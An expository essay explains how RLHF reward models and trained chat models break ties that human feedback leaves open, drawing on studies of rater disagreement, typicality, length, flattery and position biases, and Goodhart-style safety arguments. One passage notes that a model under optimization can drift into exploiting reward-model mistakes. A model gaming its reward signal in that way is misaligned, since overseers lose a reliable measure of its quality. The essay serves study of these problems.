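# How training settles an AI model's preferences where human feedback gives no verdict

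## Learning from comparisons, and the argument about ties

Developers train AI chat models partly on human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones people marked. In many pairs one answer is better, but the trained model usually has a firm preference even when neither answer is better, people disagree, or nobody compared the two.

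"Apple" and "orange" are both correct answers to the instruction "Name a fruit", and it is hard to think of a reason for marking one above the other. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave this and 95 similar prompts to 105 language models from more than twenty labs, eight times each. "Apple" made up 83% of the answers, and "orange" came up 3 times in 828. Among American undergraduates surveyed around 2004, 14% named orange first. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's. A preference of this kind means only that the model produces one answer far more often than another that is just as good.

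### How a model learns from comparisons

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a strong base model. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then went on to write about governors, online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

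Developers next fine-tune the base model on prompts paired with good written answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then collect comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons are useful because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The person who compares the answers is called a rater, though some developers use a model instead.

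The comparisons train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects scores with choices:

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

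If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If one answer scores 1 higher, it predicts that 73% will prefer that answer, and if it scores 3 higher, 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

Although the formula can represent a tie, the data may not contain one. If raters are not allowed to answer "equal" or "cannot say", a rater who has no preference and picks the left response produces the same label as a rater who is certain that it is better. Pooling several raters may not help. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a developer can pass the reward model either the percentage of votes or only the majority verdict, and that under majority rule a 6–5 split looks like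 a clear win.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. A language model under this pressure can drift into text that exploits mistakes in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting point, and the algorithm maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

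Here π is the policy, meaning the model's probability distribution over answers, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A high β keeps π close to π_ref, and as β falls, the scores increasingly determine π.

Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has the same difficulty with pairs that have no verdict.

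Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was once nearly all of what developers did after pretraining, but it is now only one part. Lambert lists three parts: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Training on preferences mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, where one would expect many ties. But a model's firm preference between equal answers need not come from the comparisons. Parikh traced the one-word answers through three openly published training pipelines and found that supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step towards the popular answers, while later training on preferences and rewards changed little. The base models already ranked the popular answer first among the leading candidates in 56–68% of categories. It is therefore unlikely that the models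 favour "oak" because raters preferred oaks.

### Underspecification and inductive bias

The same difficulty arises outside language, when fitting a curve to a few early points. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic and fitted a standard model of infection to its first days. The model has two unknowns: the number of people each carrier infects per day, and the number of days a carrier stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the data determine only the rate at which cases grow, which equals the first number minus the reciprocal of the second.

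Many combinations of infection rate and infectious period give the same early growth rate. Suppose that carriers of one disease infect 0.3 people a day for ten days, and carriers of another infect 1.2 people a day for a single day. Both outbreaks start out growing at a rate of 0.2 per day. But when the same equations are run to the end, the first outbreak peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fitted curves that agree on the observed days and then peak orders of magnitude apart.

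The starting point of the search determined which of these curves the fitting procedure returned. When the researchers changed the initial guess for the infectious period, they got a wide range of forecasts. The distribution from which they drew those guesses also had a substantial influence on the distribution of forecasts, so an arbitrary choice can shift the results as a group as well as scatter them.

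This situation is called underspecification. Many different models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, and a learning method's tendency to pick one kind of solution among them is its inductive bias. For example, gradient descent is the usual way of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. In a simple network with more adjustable weights than data points, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. This preference for small weights comes from the method rather than the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the implicit preference imposed by a training algorithm as one of the field's organizing questions.

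Large networks behave the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on the standard test was 75.9%, with a spread of about a tenth of a point, but the copies differed substantially in how well they handled images unlike those in training.

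Liu and colleagues state the limit exactly for the simplest kind of reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Comparisons can identify only the combinations of weights that affect score differences. If the two answers in every labelled pair were equally formal, the labels would carry no information about how much formality should count. The reward model would still have some weight on formality, and would apply it to the next pair that differed in formality.

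### The argument in five steps

An argument in AI safety takes off from here:

1. Human feedback leaves some preferences open.
2. Training still produces a definite reward model and a definite policy.
3. So something other than feedback fixes the preferences that feedback left open.
4. That something has directions of its own.
5. Strong optimization acts on those directions as it acts on any others.

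If all five hold, a sufficiently powerful system would push the world in directions that nobody chose. Statisticians and machine learning researchers developed most of the early steps in this argument, usually without catastrophe in mind, and writers on AI safety forums added most of the rest.

The least controversial claim is that feedback leaves preferences open. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a detailed answer and another who finds it too wordy. The usual mathematics hides such differences by assuming a single human whose desires fit some reward function. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sets out this simplification and then criticizes it. The paper adds that the choice of instructions for raters is also partly arbitrary, and that as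 of 2023 nobody had published research on its effects.

The meaning of "open", however, depends on the role that raters' judgments play, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the developers' own judgment to new cases, and then a missing verdict may only mean that nobody asked the developers. Raters may instead supply evidence about some fact, in which case more or better raters could find the answer. Or they may have authority to settle a question, much as a small legislature does, and then there may be no answer until they give one. Better data collection can close the gap in the first two roles, but in the third there may be no verdict to find.

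A reward model always gives an answer a specific score, and a policy always gives it a specific probability. Two answers can receive equal scores or equal probabilities, but exact equality is a single point on a continuous scale, and training produces it only if something holds the two values equal. An even split of labels on a pair would do this for that pair. For a pair that no one labelled, the scores depend on how the network generalizes from other pairs.

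If feedback did not fix a preference, something else did. The candidates are raters' habits, the mixture of data, the base model, the random seed and the optimizer. Raters' habits fit awkwardly in this list because they are human even when they express no human value. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely. Versions of Llama 3.1 with further training after pretraining strongly favoured 7. The base model was much closer to uniform, though 7 was its most frequent answer too. People also overuse 7 when they try to be random. Nobody values 7 over 4, and the instruction ruled out favouring either, so the habit does not express a value here. In other cases, a habit might be a rough guide to what people care about, and the tie-breaker would then be less alien than the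 argument about ties suggests.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of models with leanings of their own. It compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models. One gave its highest score for the greatest thing ever to "Love", and the other to "Freedom".

The claim about strong optimization has the least direct evidence. A reader described the mechanism in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. A good maximizer brings about whatever it scored highest, so scoring a situation far too low means a missed opportunity, while scoring one far too high means the maximizer produces it. The effect grows with the number of options. If a scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero to the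 score of each of a thousand equally good outcomes, the outcome with the highest score has an error more than three standard deviations above zero on average.

But if the thousand outcomes really are equally good, picking that one does no harm. The leaning is harmful only if it also sways choices in which people have a stake. The worry that it might rests on the claim that a world optimized for a modified version of an accurate description of human values will not be valuable by the original description. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) traces this claim to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds that without a mathematical description of the gaps between the intended objective and the learned one, nobody can tell whether they are the kind that strong optimization turns into failures. This is a reason for caution, but it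 gives no estimate of how common the dangerous gaps are, and the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF exists to limit how strong the optimization is.

### Goodhart's law without a true objective

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. For example, test scores track ability until schools begin teaching to the test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) frames the law with two correlated objectives: A, which people want but cannot easily write down, and B, the practical approximation that the machine optimizes. If the machine optimizes B hard enough, the two objectives diverge.

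Where people are truly indifferent between two answers, or have no settled view, no hidden ranking exists for the reward model to approximate. Armstrong's work starts from such gaps. A Future of Life Institute interview describes human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined, and *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* is about worlds so unlike ours that some preferences stop making sense in them, such as one with a race of willing slaves. Armstrong proposes a default penalty on moving to such worlds, which other preferences can outweigh.

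Charlie Steiner takes the point further in a sequence of posts, *Reducing Goodhart*. On Steiner's account, people are physical systems, and an observer who infers their preferences has to choose how to model them. Different reasonable choices yield different preferences, and no fact determines which set is the true one. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, it must conclude that they value lottery tickets and driving without seatbelts for their own sake. Allowing for laziness and bias avoids that conclusion, but the post *Training human models is an unsolved problem* explains that each allowance leaves the inferred values more underdetermined.

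Steiner partly accepts that if there is no target, there is no danger of missing it. The sequence's closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, rejects the idea that human values are a nearly infinitely small target that any learned proxy must miss. It proposes that landing anywhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that could reasonably be ascribed to people is enough. This seems right for two answers that fit equally well inside that blob.

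But training fills the gap whether or not a true answer exists, and how it does so has effects. We can describe what goes wrong without assuming a true A. Suppose that two training runs on the same feedback fill the gap differently, producing reward models that agree on everything people labelled. Optimizing hard for either model may produce a result that scores badly by the other, even though the feedback gives no grounds for preferring either one. Steiner recasts Goodhart's law along these lines, as divergence between sets of inferred values. The post also lists, among the bad things a value-learning system could do, resolving disagreements between ways of modelling people in a way that people dislike. People can object to how a machine settled a question even if they have no view on the question itself.

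### Noise and skew

Tie-breaking matters less if its effects average out as their direction varies between cases or runs, which makes them noise, than if they skew preferences the same way across cases, runs or developers. Three checks help distinguish noise from skew.

Researchers can retrain the model with a new random seed and hold everything else fixed, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their image classifiers. A preference that flips between runs came from chance, while one that persists came from something the runs share, such as the raters, the base model or the optimizer. A preference that came from chance can still affect all users in the same way, because a company typically serves one trained model to millions of people.

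Researchers can also average over many ties to look for an overall bias. A reward model might favour the longer of two equally good answers about cooking and the shorter of two about law, and do so every time it is retrained. Each preference would be stable, but over thousands of ties the differences in length between favoured and rejected answers could still average out to zero. If the model favours longer answers in most ties, whatever the subject, the average moves away from zero and the model has a general bias towards longer answers.

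Comparing developers shows whether the lean is common to the industry. When Parikh gave each model one vote per category, the most popular answer took an average of 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% for the most popular answer among people, so the models' habits had not cancelled out across companies. Christian and colleagues found that the leanings of reward models differed by base model. Those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma group ranked words about love and friendship higher. These leanings would partly offset each other across a market that used both base models equally, but not if most developers built on the same one.

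## When a comparison has no verdict, and how often

Two answers can lack a verdict for four reasons. A rater may be indifferent, as most people would be between "apple" and "orange" as replies to a request to name a fruit. Raters may disagree with each other. A rater may think each answer is better in some way and be unable to say which is better overall. Or nobody may have compared the two answers.

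Silence, where nobody compared the two answers, is by far the most common reason a pair has no verdict. If a model could give a thousand sensible answers to a prompt, those answers would form 499,500 pairs, and a preference dataset often contains only one of them. In many of the other pairs, one answer is better, and a reward model can often identify it by generalizing from the labelled pairs. But Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a fixed set of answer pairs does not sample what the model itself writes, so it cannot show, for example, how often the model asks a clarifying question when it could have answered directly.

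*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that raters who compare two answers generally must pick one and cannot say that the answers are incomparable. A perfectly rational person who has to choose between incomparable answers will look irrational if they choose differently on different days.

### Telling a tie from an incomparable pair

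A rater who says "neither is better" may or may not mean that the answers are equally good. Philosophers test for the difference with what Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. You then try a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea, and you like it better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. The coffee and the first tea were therefore not equally good to you, because if they had been, you would also have liked the more fragrant tea better than the coffee.

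If A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved version A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B were not equal. Joseph Raz used this argument in 1986 for a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells. A slightly better legal career would not settle the choice, as it should if the two careers had been equal. Similarly, someone who cannot choose between a chatbot's funny wedding toast and its moving one will probably still be unable to choose after the chatbot fixes a clumsy phrase in the funny one.

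There are two main objections. One is that the options have a definite ranking and the person doesn't know it. Chang replies that this is hard to believe about taste, where people usually know which of two drinks they prefer, though it is easier to believe about careers. The other is that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald", so that it is neither true nor false that the coffee is better. Chang has since agreed that the small-improvement argument does not rule this out by itself. Chang thinks such options are often "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal.

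For collecting feedback, the reason a comparison has no verdict matters mainly because raters can sometimes fix their own ignorance. A rater who doesn't know which of two medical answers is right can look it up, but can't look up how much a joke is worth relative to tenderness.

A reward model cannot represent two options as incomparable, whatever the reason. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, observes that a single reward function presupposes completeness, the assumption that for any two options either one is better or they are equal. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to data in which people split evenly between A and B, 73% prefer A+ to A, and people still split evenly between A+ and B. No set of scores fits all three facts, because equal scores for A and B would imply that 73% also prefer A+ to B. If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores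 put A+ above B and B above A, although no majority of raters expressed either preference. These scores predict a 58–42 split on both of the evenly divided pairs, and they predict that 65% of people prefer A+ to A, instead of 73%.

How much this matters depends on the choice. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* explains that when two options are equally good, one has sufficient reason to choose either and can just pick one. Wang thinks that picking is also fine for some incomparable options, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. Picking seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. A system that turns every choice into a comparison of scores cannot detect cases like the student's.

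There is no good estimate of how often raters find two answers incomparable. Testing for this requires a third answer that slightly improves on one of the two, and the usual datasets contain only pairs.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

Disagreement is easier to count, because this only requires showing the same pair to several people. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four raters compared the answers in each pair and either called a tie or marked their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

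A pair counted as diverging if raters favoured different answers, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Since the rule leaves out mild disagreements, the share of pairs with any disagreement must be somewhat higher.

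The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the reasons for the divergence into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have more than one reason, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
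| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts, broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues found that over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt, and they conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes by raters. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed over whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described how robust a server it was, while the other produced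 a command prompt and waited for input.

I would make this claim a little more weakly if the table were the only evidence, because the reasons in it come from researchers who read the answers, not from the raters.

A tired rater who happens to pick the shorter of two answers at random leaves the same record as a rater who dislikes long answers. Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was only moderate (κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

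Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether many labels express preferences at all. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people can answer questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some apparent differences in taste may therefore come from people with no view. But the inconsistency was also skewed in particular directions, so neither group of researchers found the balanced, random error that averaging would remove.

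Standard reward models still give the two answers in these pairs clearly different scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One type learned to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly from the raters' combined labels. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 where they diverged. The gap was 1.34 where raters had significant preferences in both directions, so it was no smaller when disagreement was sharper. Even where most raters called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

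Bradley–Terry reward models also strongly favoured one answer when raters called a tie. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public model, gave its favoured answer an average 84% chance of winning where raters agreed on a winner and 76% where most of them called a tie. These averages can't fall below 50%, because they are always for the answer the model favours, and where most raters called a tie, a minority may still have had a real preference. Even so, eight points is a small difference between agreed wins and ties.

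Zhang and colleagues trained models on every rater's label instead of the majority's. The models became less confident overall but still treated pairs that raters disagreed on much like pairs they agreed on. This is probably because the test pairs were new, so a model would have to predict from the text alone that people would disagree. A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer was better at identifying disagreement, scoring 0.16 higher than standard models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

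### When written principles do not settle it

Developers could try to settle such pairs by writing down principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, using 21 principles from an earlier project that had asked members of the public for chatbot rules, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". They took pairs of answers from two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair and principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer followed the principle better, or that neither clearly did.

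Every pair then falls under one of three headings:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other one.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either reached a consensus or were all indifferent. Each of the 21 principles was indifferent on more than half of the pairs in both datasets.

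In one case where the principles conflict, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is right. One answer offers to discuss how belief in God can be good for the friend, and the other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. GPT-4o judged the first better for balancing both sides and avoiding harm, and the second more helpful and obedient. The human rater chose the first, but the listed principles didn't require that choice. Razeghi notes that the judgment that decides such a pair has to come from somewhere else, perhaps the instructions to raters or a rule for combining votes, and that nobody can recover it from the label.

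A longer list of principles would not necessarily help. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create more conflict, while making principles more specific reduces conflict but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

Raters sometimes went against the principles even when the principles agreed. On HH-RLHF, they chose against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4% for general preference, 14.0% when raters judged safety and 20.0% when they judged helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that seems too strong. A consensus may consist of a single principle, such as not appearing to give professional advice, while the other twenty favor neither answer. A rater who overrides that one principle to get a clearer answer may have a good reason.

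The bigger weakness is that GPT-4o decided what each principle favoured. GPT-4o's own overall preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when a model is checked against its own judgments. The 28.9% therefore measures how often people disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of the principles, which is not quite the same as how often they broke the principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that even deciding whether an answer "rejects cruelty" can take discretion. The shares of conflict and indifference also depend on GPT-4o's reading.

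Comparisons where principles conflict show which principles tend to take priority. Buyl and colleagues used them to rank the principles for each rater or model, much as chess ratings rank players from their games. They then measured how much two rankings differ by the share of pairs of principles they put in opposite order, which is 0% for identical rankings and about 50% on average for unrelated ones. Human raters on HH-RLHF gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness and free speech.

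Reward models trained on these human labels came fairly close to the human ranking, differing from it by 14–21% on HH-RLHF and about 16% on PKU-SafeRLHF. For comparison, the human safety labels on PKU-SafeRLHF differed from the general human labels by 32%. The language models then trained with these reward models differed from the human ranking much more, by 44–71% on HH-RLHF and 48–52% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and none was closer to it than before the training. Released models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differed by 16–53%.

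This suggests that priorities can get lost between the reward model and the final model, but the evidence for that step is weak. The researchers asked each language model which of two answers was better, instead of looking at what it wrote. On HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B disagreed with the consensus 66% of the time even before the training, while random guessing would disagree about 50% of the time. Much of the gap may exist because a small model has trouble with the question.

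### When a split is an error

Whether developers should average disagreement away depends on what they want the labels for, and so on which of Coyne's three roles the raters fill. If raters extend the designers' judgment, a split usually means some of them misread what the designers wanted. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project largely used raters this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

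A split is also an error if raters are judging a matter of fact, such as whether a program runs. A majority vote can then be more reliable than any one rater. If each of five raters is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, and adding raters improves this further.

But raters may be giving evidence about what a population prefers, and then the split is what the model should learn. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers. With enough representative raters, a majority vote will almost always favor short answers, so adding raters makes the majority verdict a worse estimate of what people want. Coyne recommends giving the reward model the percentage in such cases, and warns against using agreement between raters as a test of quality.

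The third possibility is that raters have authority to decide. A 60–40 vote may then settle the comparison even though the minority made no mistake. Coyne argues that majority rule needs a moral defence here, and that a common one is that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. That defence is weaker for a group whose tastes put it in the minority on nearly every comparison.

On this account, most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found do not look like errors. Labels about invented facts are evidence about the world, so a majority vote makes sense for them. Length and format depend on what users prefer, so those labels should be read as percentages. The decision to refuse a request might belong to the designers or to the public, and someone has to choose between them before a split among annotators can be interpreted. Coyne therefore suggests separating these dimensions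 and collecting labels for each in its own way.

Instructions rarely tell raters which role they have. InstructGPT's raters were told to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Different raters may then answer different questions about the same pair, and Coyne thinks this may partly explain why they so often disagree. The HelpSteer2 developers left pairs with high disagreement out of their public release. That is reasonable if the disagreements were mistakes, but if they were differences in taste, it removed the examples that could have taught a reward model that people differ.

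## How raters break ties, and what the reward model learns from it

Suppose raters compare a thousand pairs in which the two answers differ only in length, and they have no preference in any pair. The form requires a choice, and they pick the longer answer 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels best when it also predicts 60%. If d is the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's, this means 1 / (1 + e^−d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. If the raters had split evenly, the best-fitting d would have been 0.

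So a forced choice creates no preference if raters who don't care choose at random, with equal odds. If they share a habit, the reward model learns it as a preference, and nothing in the labels distinguishes the habit from a real preference. If 20% of raters want longer answers and the other 80% choose at random, the group also picks the longer answer 60% of the time, which produces the same gap of 0.405. More labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

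A single reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, even where the labels give no reason to favour either. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Across ten reward models trained on the dataset, the average score gap was 0.003, but the standard deviation was 0.22. A gap of 0.22 corresponds to a 55–45 preference, and which answer it favours depends on which of the ten models a developer uses. This variation between models is noise, whereas a habit of picking longer answers, if raters shared it, would push all ten models the same way.

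### A preference for familiar text

Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency in raters typicality bias. To measure it, they scored how conventional a text is by the average log-probability per token that a base model assigns to it, which tends to be high for conventional wording.

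The researchers' main data came from HelpSteer, in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to predict which answer was rated more helpful from the difference in log-probability, their measure of typicality. If typicality had no effect, its weight would be about zero. The weight was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5's, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

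An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42–47% higher odds of getting the better rating. It would win about 59% of otherwise even pairs, close to the invented 60% in the length example. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor, the weights on typicality fell only to 0.46 and 0.49.

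This is good evidence that typical answers get higher helpfulness ratings than their correctness explains, but weaker evidence that raters use familiarity to break ties. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and a language model finds clear, grammatical text easier to predict, so part of the weight may reflect real quality. Length may contribute too, because words late in a long answer are often easier to predict, and the regression has no term for length. The outcome is which answer got the higher rating, so the regression can't represent pairs that raters found equally helpful. A more direct test would be to reword one answer so that it is more or less conventional but equally clear, and ask raters to choose.

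The researchers also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Across five base models, the chosen answer was the one the model assigned a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. These comparisons do not control for quality, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets, so they are better evidence of how widespread the pattern is than of its cause.

If typicality bias is what it appears to be, different developers would share it, because the psychology behind it is not specific to any company's raters. The bias is modest in a single comparison, but reinforcement learning can amplify small score gaps.

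### Length, lists and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran an experiment closer to the direct test for five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other so that side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. The researchers then gave the same pairs to four reward models trained on the Skywork preference dataset and to three chat models acting as judges.

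People chose the padded answer in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% for people and 47.5% for the reward models. The reward models chose the list version about 90% of the time, but people liked lists about as much. The reward models also chose flattering answers about as often as people, who did so in about 50% of pairs, while the chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did so in about 75–85%. A developer who replaces human raters with a chat model may therefore also change how ties are broken.

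Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these leanings in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. If the answers had been equal in every other way, which they surely were not, these shares would correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. An expert answer, for example, may be more accurate and also contain more jargon, so a rater who picks it for its accuracy also teaches the reward model to favour jargon. This would help explain why reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did when little else differed.

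This explanation fits length less well. According to the paper, the correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training labels as in the padded pairs, where people mostly did not choose the longer answer. The labels are therefore an unlikely source of the reward models' tendency to score padded answers higher. The base model is one other possible source.

With only 100 pairs per feature, the percentages for people could be off by nearly ten points in either direction, and the raters for vagueness were three of the researchers. The researchers also showed that such leanings are fairly easy to change once someone has noticed the feature. They added 500 to 1,000 training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. The share of pairs in which reward models chose that feature then fell by 15 points for length, 26 for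 jargon and 30 for vagueness, while scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

### Position on the screen

A position habit affects a reward model differently from a length habit, because position is not a property of the answer. Suppose raters with no view pick the answer on the left 60% of the time. If the developer randomizes the order, each answer appears on the left in half of its comparisons and wins 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of them, so the fitted reward gap is zero. But if a new model's answers always appear on the left, the habit produces a gap of 0.405 in favour of whatever distinguishes those answers.

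Swapping the order of the answers is also a useful test. If a rater's verdict follows the position instead of the answer, the content did not decide it. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people compared answers from four models side by side, and GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each person. Position biased GPT-4o's choices more than it biased people's.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested what happens when length is removed as a tie-breaker. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four models judged the summaries in pairs and could not declare a tie. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then had the models revise their summaries until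 each was about a tenth as long as its article. After the revision, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

Position strongly affected the judges' choices in these length-matched pairs. In 24–53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judge chose the same position in both orders, and so a different summary each time. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured position was the one next to the article. The effect was clearest in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose favoured position switched when the article moved. When the article came before the summaries, it chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the first in both orders for 7% and the second for 26%.

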